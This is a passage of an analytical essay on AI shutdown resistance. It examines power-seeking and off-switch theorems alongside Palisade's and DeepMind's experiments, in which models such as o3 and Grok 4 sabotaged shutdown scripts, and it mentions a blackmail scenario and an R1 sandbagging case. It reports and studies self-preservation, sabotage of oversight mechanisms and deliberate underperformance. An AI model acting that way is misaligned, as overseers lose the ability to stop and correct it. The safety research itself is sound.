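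Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, staying on could mean collecting losses forever, and swapping one loss for another might still leave shutdown as the best option. Their most important assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible reward functions. They need it to get from the fraction of goals that favour a behaviour to the probability of that behaviour. They list it among the simplifications they would like later work to examine.

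### Whether training draws goals at random

Thorstad considers this assumption implausible. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Most people would walk away because they have learned not to steal, even if they had never seen an albino snake. Adding more misdeeds to the list wouldn't change that. But if every goal compatible with past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each addition. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems are much more like the person, in that they learn general features of situations, such as theft, and apply them to cases outside their training.

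The objection also bears on the earlier theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Likewise, a rearranged reward function describes a different agent, and the number of agents that can be described this way isn't evidence about how training produces real ones.

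Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some arrangements more likely than others, but argue that it may still be hard to find arrangements that don't favour harmful power-seeking.

The reply is stronger than it looks, because the counting argument doesn't require every arrangement to be equally likely. Suppose that training makes each arrangement that favours shutdown 27 times as likely as each of the others. With three places in the room, the agent then avoids shutdown with probability $3/(3+27)$, or 10%. With a thousand places, the same weighting gives a probability of about 97%. So a defender of these theorems needs to claim only that the influence of training grows more slowly than the number of alternatives. Thorstad's examples suggest that it can grow as fast, since someone who has learned that harming people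 is wrong rejects all the crimes on the list, however many there are.

Whether a system has learned anything comparable about shutdown depends on its training. Thorstad grants some cause for worry here, because current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, and he accepts that adding more could make systems safer. But a gap in training doesn't make every goal equally likely. In Krakovna and Kramar's own example, the game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin always at the end of the level later ran to the end and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. They had learned the wrong goal, but one that training had repeatedly rewarded. An agent rewarded constantly for finishing tasks, and hardly ever for stopping, might resist shutdown for the same reason. We would then be predicting resistance from what the agent had practised, and the number of goals compatible with its training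 would add little to the prediction.

Thorstad's second argument challenges the counting itself by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten resting places and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland with probability 10/13. If counting states predicts behaviour, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, which would make the problem easy to fix. But if a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

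We could count only the differences that matter to the agent. All the sheep-counting states might then count as one. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards depend on the items a player holds and not on each separate screen. But this requires us to know which differences the agent cares about, which is much of what the counting was supposed to spare us from having to know.

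In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow shares the doubt about random goals but grants them for the sake of argument, and finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires is equally likely to prefer either option in a single choice between two. This is compatible with the 3/4 in the corridor example, because the agent there chooses again once it enters the room. If chance assigned it to A, B or C instead, it would be as likely to prefer shutdown as the room, provided rewards are distributed symmetrically around their average, as Gallow assumes.

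Agents with random desires therefore tend to favour having further choices, which is not the same as favouring survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the plans open to it begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Turner and colleagues get their result because shutdown usually removes later choices. But an agent that follows this tendency would accept a considerable risk of being shut down if the alternative left it with no further choices.

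Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve one's current desires, which is closer to the shutdown problem. An agent with that tendency may be unwilling to let people switch it off to change its desires. Gallow doesn't think any of these tendencies is strong enough to make catastrophe the default outcome, since an option can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely.

### A game in which deferring is best

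In the counting theorems, the agent knows its own goal but the analyst does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular human but doesn't know for sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind. It can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human either to allow it or to switch the robot off. The human knows how good the action would be and chooses rationally.

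Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (70%) | Action is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never does worse by waiting for the human to allow or block its action, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0. A robot 99% sure that its action is good would still wait, since waiting is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

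Like Thornley's agents, the robot wants to do well by its own goal, but the game falls outside his First Theorem. That theorem assumes that tampering with the button changes only the chance of a press. In this game, tampering also makes the outcome when nobody presses it worse, because the robot's action may then be bad, whereas the action is certain to be good if the robot waits and nobody switches it off.

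The advantage of waiting disappears if the human makes enough mistakes. Suppose the human in the example gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $7 - 10e$, which is less than 4 once $e$ exceeds 0.3. With these symmetrical payoffs, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. A robot that is certain what the human wants has nothing to gain by waiting, and if it expects the human to make any mistakes, it has a reason to disable the switch.

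### When the agent knows something the human does not

The original game also assumes that the robot has no relevant information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human rational. In its main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. Another agent has written the deletion code, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

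| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human can't tell which code is on offer. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human agrees. Counting a refusal as 0, the average payoff over both versions is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so waiting is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. The best plan bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the assistant wants exactly what the human wants and the human makes no mistakes. Bypassing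 it leaves the human better off, so an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily have goals that conflict with its user's.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant has observed, it is optimal for the assistant to always defer to the human, and if the assistant knows everything the human has observed, it never needs to defer. When neither knows everything the other has observed, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer *less* often. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

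Other assumptions of the original game also matter, such as the assumption that asking the human doesn't lower the payoff. In the first example, waiting was worth only 3 more than acting, so the robot would act on its own if the delay lowered the payoff by more than 3.

Some of the theorems therefore favour resisting shutdown and others favour accepting it, but they don't contradict one another, because they concern agents with different goals and knowledge. A patient agent whose reward function was drawn evenly at random will probably avoid shutdown. An agent that is unsure what its user wants, and knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, will do best by leaving its off switch alone.

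## What an observation can show about a proved theorem

If the proofs of these theorems are valid, no agent's behaviour could refute or confirm them. Euclid, for example, proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to two right angles. A triangle drawn on a globe from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole has three right angles. Measuring those angles shows only that the globe's surface isn't flat, which doesn't refute Euclid's proof.

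Suppose an agent seemed to meet all six conditions of Thornley's First Theorem, preferred to stay on, and still left its shutdown button alone. Then either the proof contains a mistake, which a careful reader could find without observing any agent, or we were wrong about this agent.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine would have objected that experience could lead us to revise even logic and mathematics. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he also thought that we prefer to change as little as possible, starting with our least central beliefs. Our beliefs about what a particular language model prefers are much less central than logic, so on his view we would revise them first.

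What an observation can tell us is whether the conditions hold of the system we are observing.

### The four cases

The cases below cover an agent that faces Thornley's choice at the button and might want to stay on. They differ in whether the agent meets the theorem's conditions and whether it resists shutdown.

| | Agent tries to prevent the press | Agent leaves the button alone |
|---|---|---|
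| It meets the conditions and prefers to stay on | Predicted | Excluded |
| It fails a condition or lacks that preference | Possible | Possible |

The First Theorem excludes only one of the four cases. An agent that fails the conditions may resist for other reasons. For example, a ten-line program that deletes every file with "shutdown" in its name will disable a shutdown script without planning even one step ahead, so it fails Backward Induction. Such an agent may also do nothing, perhaps because it is strongly averse to tampering.

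An experimenter therefore can't tell from resistance alone whether an agent meets the conditions. If the agent leaves the button alone, the experimenter learns more, because that agent can't both meet the conditions and prefer to stay on. In either case, the experiment has to measure prevention, not non-compliance.

### How much an observation should change our minds

Some invented numbers show how large this difference can be. Suppose that, before the experiment, we think there is a 0.2 chance that a model meets the conditions and prefers to stay on. If it does, the experimenters will record resistance with probability 0.95. The theorem would justify a probability of 1, but their logs might miss an attempt. If it doesn't, they will record resistance with probability 0.6, because the model might resist for some other reason.

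Out of 100 such models, 20 meet the conditions and have the preference, and 19 of these resist. Of the other 80, 48 resist. So if we see a model resist, the probability that it is one of the 20 is

$$\frac{19}{19+48} \approx 0.28,$$

and if we see it leave the button alone, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+32} \approx 0.03.$$

Resistance raises our estimate from 0.2 to 0.28, while its absence lowers it to about a seventh of what it was.

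The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which comes from other possible explanations of resistance. The instructions may have been unclear, the model may have been imitating the robots in its training text, or training may have given it a habit of finishing tasks. The more likely these causes are to produce resistance by themselves, the less we learn from seeing it.

| Chance of resistance from other causes | Estimate after resistance | Estimate after no resistance |
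|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

A single episode of resistance would be strong evidence that the conditions hold if other causes hardly ever produced resistance, but almost no evidence if they nearly always did. An experimenter can therefore make the same behaviour much more informative by ruling out a rival explanation.

Repeating the same experiment is a poor substitute because an ambiguous prompt is equally ambiguous in every run. If the ambiguity caused the resistance, later runs add almost no evidence. Resistance in ten out of ten runs would raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.96 only if the runs were independent evidence.

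### A limit on confidence

Thornley points out that we can't be more confident that an agent won't tamper than we are that it violates at least one of his conditions. This is because a claim can't be more probable than one that follows from it.

The limit needs a small correction, because an agent can meet all the conditions of the First Theorem and still have no preference about the button, and so no reason to tamper with it. Suppose we are 70% confident that an agent violates a condition, and think there is a 10% chance that it meets them all but doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. The limit on our confidence then rises from 70% to 80%.

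The correction matters most for a single choice. Over many choices, Thornley can appeal to the Second Theorem, which suggests that a useful agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about shutdown. An agent that never tampers across many varied situations has therefore probably violated a condition.

The limit is only an upper bound. In the example with 100 models, we are 80% confident that a given model either fails a condition or lacks the preference, yet only 33 of the 100 leave the button alone. Showing that a model violates a condition removes one reason to expect tampering, but not the others.

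### Bell's theorem

Physicists have already dealt with a famous case in which experiments conflicted with the consequence of a theorem. In 1964 John Bell proved a result about pairs of particles that leave a common source and undergo measurement far apart. In a later version of the theorem, an experimenter on one side chooses measurement $a$ or $a'$, an experimenter on the other chooses $b$ or $b'$, and each records +1 or −1. Let $E(a,b)$ be the average of the two results multiplied together. If the common source explains all the correlations, and nothing done on one side influences the other, then

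$$|E(a,b)+E(a,b')| + |E(a',b)-E(a',b')| \le 2.$$

Quantum mechanics predicts values of up to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. Experiments since the 1970s have nearly all agreed with quantum mechanics, and in 2015 physicists closed the two main loopholes in the earlier tests.

These results show that the assumptions of Bell's theorem can't all be true of the world, though the theorem itself still holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), anyone who accepts the results must reject "some one or other of these conditions", and physicists still disagree about which. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the arrangement of one piece of apparatus can affect results far away. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation deny that a measurement has only one outcome. Others question whether the choice of measurement is independent of the state of the particles.

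The experiments were so informative because they produced a result that the theorem rules out if Bell's assumptions are true. A value of 1.5 would have been compatible with those assumptions being either true or false. Similarly, reports of shutdown resistance are consistent with what Thornley's theorem implies for agents that meet its conditions, but we might also see the same behavior in agents that don't.

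A more striking result doesn't necessarily show more. In one standard experiment, two particles always give opposite results when their detectors point the same way. Bell constructed simple models that produce this pattern without any influence between the two sides, though popular accounts often present it as proof of "spooky action at a distance". The more revealing results come from detectors set at an angle to each other, where the correlation is imperfect and much less dramatic. Similarly, a transcript in which a model blackmails its supervisor may be alarming but provide little evidence about whether the agent meets Thornley's conditions.

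### The Allais choices

Decision theory has a precedent closer to Thornley's subject. According to a standard theorem, an agent's preferences fit the pattern of maximising expected utility exactly when they are complete, transitive and continuous (a technical requirement), and satisfy *independence*. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.

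In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

- **First choice:** 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Second choice:** an 11% chance of 100, or a 10% chance of 500.

Allais claimed that very prudent people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. If $u$ is the utility of each prize, the first preference implies

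$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utilities can satisfy both, so nobody who chooses this way is maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 people did so.

The theorem still holds, because it never implied that people maximise expected utility. Economists concluded that many people violate one of its conditions, usually independence, and developed other theories to describe them. Many economists still regard expected utility as the right standard for how people *ought* to choose, but Allais rejected that too. Mongin (2018) argues in *The Allais Paradox* that Allais's original point was about the "rational man", not the "real man", and that others later turned it into an empirical refutation.

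Thornley also uses conditions of this kind in what he calls constructive decision theory, which studies how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build them that way, rather than how agents do choose or should choose. An experiment showing that useful agents violate a condition would be welcome for this purpose, because it might reveal a way to build useful agents that leave their shutdown buttons alone.

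### Which assumption to blame

Mongin also points out that the Allais choices count against expected utility as a whole, and that blaming independence takes a further argument. That argument treats each choice as a two-stage gamble, with an 89% chance of a result that is the same for both options and an 11% chance of going on to a second stage, where the options differ. The shared result is 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this result shouldn't affect which option a person prefers, so their preference should be the same in both choices.

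But this assumes that people treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. It also assumes that they believe the stated probabilities and care only about the money. Someone who would feel foolish after turning down a certain fortune and winning nothing cares about more than the money.

How experimenters present the gambles seems to matter. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected data from 81 experiments and found the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the experimenter states the overall probabilities instead of describing a gamble in stages. Experimenters using different designs might therefore reach different verdicts on the same condition.

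Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because it yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

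Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they tried the same approach by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

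Suppose a language model leaves its shutdown script alone, although it seemed to want to finish its task. It may violate one of Thornley's conditions, for instance by disliking tampering regardless of its effects. Or it may meet them all and have no preference about shutdown. It may also have failed to notice that it could edit the script, or expected the editing to use up time it needed for the task. In these last two cases, the First Theorem does not apply to the model's situation.

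We can be nearly sure that something on the list is false and still know little about any one item. Suppose the original 0.2 came from a 0.5 chance that the model meets the conditions and an independent 0.4 chance that it prefers to stay on. After we see it leave the button alone, the probability that both are true falls to 0.03, but the probability that it meets the conditions falls only to 0.39, and the probability that it prefers to stay on falls only to 0.27.

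The next step is to check each item separately, as astronomers did when they looked for Neptune. An experimenter could find out whether the model knew it could edit the script, or what it prefers when no button is involved.

### Explaining resistance with expected utility

Researchers who connect theory with experiment don't always separate these steps. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) begin *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* with the experiment in which a shutdown script interrupts a set of maths problems, and report that several leading models sometimes subverted the script. They then explain that, under standard expected utility theory, an agent is "rationally required" to get round the shutdown instruction if doing so to finish the task has higher utility.

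The explanation depends on the agent's utilities. An agent that assigns higher utility to obeying the instruction will obey it, and the theory fits this agent equally well. Benavoli and colleagues describe some models that circumvented the shutdown and others that allowed it. Unless we can find out a model's utilities independently, we can only infer them from what it did, and then whatever it did will appear to maximise them.

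They also mention a result that this account doesn't readily explain. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt, even though developers usually intend the system prompt to take priority. Expected utility theory doesn't predict this, though we could fit the result to the theory by saying that the models assign a different utility to obeying the same instruction in a different place.

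Thornley's conclusion is conditional, and he offers his theorems as a guide to finding agents that are both useful and safe to shut down. But Benavoli and colleagues describe him as having proved that no agent can be both.

The paper's solution gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task could compensate for disobeying it. Whether this solution works is a mathematical and engineering question. The proof would be just as valid if every model in the experiment had shut down on request, so the experiment motivates the theory but does not test it.

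Thorstad is much more sceptical about the dangers, but he also sees a possible match between theory and experiment. He suggests that the First Theorem may describe well the models that kept working on their maths problems when nobody had asked them to allow shutdown. That may be right, but a model that simply follows its clearest instruction would behave the same way, whether or not it has a consistent preference about staying on.

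### From present resistance to future catastrophe

Some people use the experiments to argue for a much larger conclusion, with or without a theorem. Thorstad reconstructs their reasoning as an "Empirical Argument" in three steps:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects).

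Thorstad doesn't expect opponents to dispute the first two steps. He objects to the move from the second to the third, and gives four reasons, all based on the maths-problem experiment. The models' actions threatened no serious harm, let alone a catastrophe. The experiment was a single study of a single task. Once the models were told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. Later researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer.

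The first objection seems to me the most serious. Interrupting a list of maths problems does nobody any harm, so a model that skips the interruption might not do so if people were in danger. The objection that this is a single study is weaker against the argument as a whole, because other experimenters have found resistance with quite different designs, including the blackmail scenario that Thorstad himself describes. But more studies of fictional or low-stakes situations would still leave open whether models would resist shutdown in a real catastrophe.

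The Empirical Argument is a forecast that a pattern found in present systems and minor situations will continue in future systems and extreme situations. We should judge it as we judge other forecasts, by asking how similar the cases are and whether the pattern has persisted as systems have changed. It includes no premises about preferences, transitivity or patience, so a proof that language models violate Completeness would not weaken it. If every future model shut down when told to, the forecast would be wrong, but Thornley's theorems would still be true.

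Theory can still play a part in the second step. Thorstad notes that some advocates strengthen this step by arguing that known ways to prevent resistance are inadequate, and he cites Thornley, and Soares and colleagues, as examples. But Thornley's case against relying on a trained aversion to tampering rests mostly on arguments outside his proofs, and better methods for examining trained models could weaken that case without affecting the proofs.

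## Unclear instructions and doubtful authority as explanations

The most widely reported cases of shutdown resistance come from a maths-problem experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The models may have resisted because the prompt told them to solve the problems without making clear whether the shutdown took priority. A model may also doubt that a shutdown order comes from someone entitled to give it. Either could lead a model to resist even if it has no settled preference about staying on.

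### Palisade's maths problems

In Palisade's set-up, the model works in an isolated computer environment and requests the problems one at a time. After the warning, it can request the next problem and lose the chance to finish, or it can interfere with the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance.

The first results appeared in May 2025. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) lists how many runs out of 100 ended in resistance, with and without a sentence asking the model to allow the shutdown.

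| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |

One polite sentence removed more than nine-tenths of o3's resistance, which already suggests that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish then ran a larger study for Palisade with thirteen models. According to the news site ScienceAlert, eight of the models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials without instructions on how to respond to a shutdown, and six did so when the prompt told them to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the prompt told them to avoid it.

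The rates are more informative than these counts, which treat a model that interferes once in 1,000 trials the same as one that nearly always interferes. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. He doesn't find this surprising, since the experimenters had given the models a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. When the user prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5.

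Grok 4 behaved differently. Its rates, as Thorstad and ScienceAlert report them, varied greatly with the instruction and where it appeared.

| Instruction about shutdown | Grok 4's rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow it (user prompt) | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task (user prompt) | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction (user prompt) | 2% |
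| Allow it (system prompt) | 97% |

The fall to 2% is good evidence that wording affects the behaviour, but ambiguity does not seem to explain all of it. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of its runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and that instruction already puts shutdown ahead of the task. The final wording states the same priority more broadly and much more insistently.

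The 97% figure is also hard to explain by ambiguity alone. If models resisted only because they couldn't tell which instruction ranked higher, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have reduced resistance. Benavoli and colleagues noted that it made most models more likely to resist. Perhaps models give more weight to the message that contains their task, regardless of which message their developers meant to have authority. That would still be a misunderstanding about priority, but it would come from the model's training, and a careful prompt-writer couldn't have foreseen it.

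Press reports have sometimes failed to distinguish an instruction's wording from its placement. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes Palisade's most emphatic instruction and then reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, without mentioning the system prompt. Clearer wording in the user prompt nearly eliminated Grok 4's resistance, but a reader of the article could easily conclude that clearer wording increased it.

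Palisade's researchers accepted that ambiguity might contribute but said it "can't be the whole explanation". They thought it more likely that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, had taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

### DeepMind's follow-up

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They didn't yet have Palisade's code, so they rebuilt the environment from transcripts Palisade had released. They then changed the instructions step by step, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each version, and measured how often the model complied immediately by requesting the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

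| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

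They also gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini the two versions with clear precedence, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The true rate of resistance could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3% given no failures in 1,000 runs, or about 0.6% given none in 500. Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that more runs or a modified environment might bring the resistance back.

In the replacement version, the message told the model that the operators would wipe it as well as shut down the machine, which should have provoked any drive to survive. Thorstad reads this condition almost the opposite way, as giving the model a reason for the shutdown. Both effects could be present, because news of a planned replacement is a threat and also makes the order look deliberate and legitimate. Compliance was already at 100% before the researchers added the threat, so the condition could only show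 whether a threat would override a clear instruction, and would miss a weaker wish to survive that the instruction outweighed.

The version with the finished task avoids this difficulty because it kept the original instructions. An agent that valued its own survival should also resist shutdown after finishing the maths, since shutdown is just as final then. None of the three models did. This is fairly strong evidence that these models have no general survival drive strong enough to affect what they do in this environment.

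It is much weaker evidence against Thornley's conditions, because a model whose only goal is to finish the problems has no preference about being shut down afterwards, and so no reason to tamper. A clear instruction could also change the model's preferences, as with Thorstad's dog.

### What the traces add

The researchers also read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote just after the shutdown message. In the version with the advance warning, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. Its text often also raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. This possibility appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes under the original instructions and 89% of those with the warning, according to a classification by Gemini 2.5 Pro that people checked on a sample.

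These percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. Converting them into numbers of episodes makes the pattern clearer.

| Non-compliant episodes per 1,000 | Original instructions | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model wonders whether the shutdown is part of the challenge | about 307 | about 142 |
| It doesn't | about 623 | about 18 |

The warning removed nearly all the non-compliance in which the model took the message at face value, but only about half of the rest. We would expect this if the warning largely resolved the model's uncertainty about what to do when a shutdown message came, but did less to resolve its uncertainty about whether the message was a genuine order or a move in a game.

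The evidence is only suggestive, because the published percentages don't cover the episodes in which the model complied. If the idea of a puzzle came up just as often in the model's reasoning in those episodes, it wouldn't explain why the model resisted in the others.

### Two measures of resistance

DeepMind's and Palisade's rates are not directly comparable because the teams defined non-compliance differently. DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model looked around its files and then complied. Palisade did not count such cases as failures.

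Without an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted in 9 of Palisade's first 100 runs, while DeepMind found it non-compliant in 93% of episodes. With such an instruction, the figures were 0 and 16%. The two environments differed somewhat, but much of the gap probably arises because Palisade counted resistance and DeepMind counted non-compliance. Under the original instructions, Gemini's most notable alternatives to complying included submitting its answers early and saving its results. An employee who hears that the power is about to go off might do either without resisting.

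The stricter measure therefore exaggerates resistance under the original instructions, but it makes Gemini's 100% more impressive. Gemini had to request the next problem at once in every episode, not just refrain from successful sabotage.

Some attempts to comply also fail the strict measure. Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. DeepMind's final wording therefore told the model to keep requesting problems, as well as giving shutdown precedence. Thorstad attributes the success to the instruction to keep requesting problems. Since the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%.

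Palisade had meanwhile published its own tests of clearer wording, which didn't eliminate resistance in every model. To find out why, DeepMind's team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in DeepMind's environment and found that they reduced resistance less than DeepMind's prompts did. A person would probably treat the two wordings as equivalent, and the researchers took the difference as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to instructions, perhaps too sensitive.

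A small replication avoids the problem of different measures by scoring both sets of prompts the same way. A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, used Palisade's code and scoring to test o4-mini 100 times with each set. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). Palisade reported 23.4%. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, the model never resisted.

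The project supports both teams' findings, though 100 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The participant changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions together, so the project can't show which change was responsible. Palisade had also already instructed o4-mini to allow shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task. Like Grok 4, o4-mini resisted even though the prompt had put shutdown ahead of the task.

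### Whether a person would have understood

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the version with the advance warning wasn't very ambiguous. The commenter compared it to being asked to take a maths quiz and told to let anyone who comes for your pen take it, and asked whether you would then try to hide the pen. The commenter agreed that clearer wording might make the behaviour more reliable, but still found it odd that the model resisted at all.

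DeepMind's researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. The maths problems are trivial, and then a dramatic announcement interrupts them. If a player is about to pick up the key to the next door and a voice warns that taking it will end the game early, the player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game. The researchers thought Gemini was interpreting the shutdown message in much the same way.

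The reply fits the traces well, since Gemini's traces mentioned a possible hidden challenge in 89% of its failures after the warning. But it also changes the explanation from unclear instructions to doubt about whether they were serious, because the player in the escape room understands the voice perfectly. If this is what happened, the artificial situation was mainly at fault, and rewriting the instructions helped because it led the model to treat the order as serious.

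The comparison also fits the original instructions better than the ones the commenter had in mind. If the organisers tell a player beforehand to let the game end when the voice speaks, the announcement is no longer a surprise, and the player has much less reason to treat it as a trick. A suspicious player might still do so, reasoning that the organisers wouldn't have mentioned it unless it mattered. Whether or not that inference is reasonable, a model would draw it from the instruction only if it were also inclined to look for a puzzle.

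This explanation is not entirely reassuring, because an agent doing real work could mistake a real shutdown order for a test. DeepMind's researchers accept this and describe it as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than misalignment, in which a model pursues its own agenda. The distinction matters for explaining the behaviour, but an operator who urgently needs the agent to stop has the same problem in both cases.

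### How much ambiguity explains

For o3, GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearer prompts removed nearly all the resistance in this one environment. Grok 4's resistance rate also fell, to 2%, but only with a much more emphatic prompt. In most of the runs, then, the resistance probably would not have occurred without unclear instructions and doubts about whether the situation was real.

Unclear instructions and doubtful authority can't be the whole cause, because the models responded to the same prompts so differently. Without an instruction about shutdown, Grok 4 resisted 93% of the time, while Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never did. Any ambiguity in the prompt was the same for every model and permitted either response, so something else must explain why some models nearly always continued the task. Palisade's suggestion about reinforcement learning is one possible explanation, though its researchers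 said it needed further work.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), use Palisade's experiment as an example of unclear user intent. They propose that if clarifying the priorities eliminates a behaviour, the ambiguity probably caused it. They apply this test to an experiment on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in which DeepSeek's R1 model read that it would not be deployed, and would undergo "unlearning", if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could have answered nearly every question.

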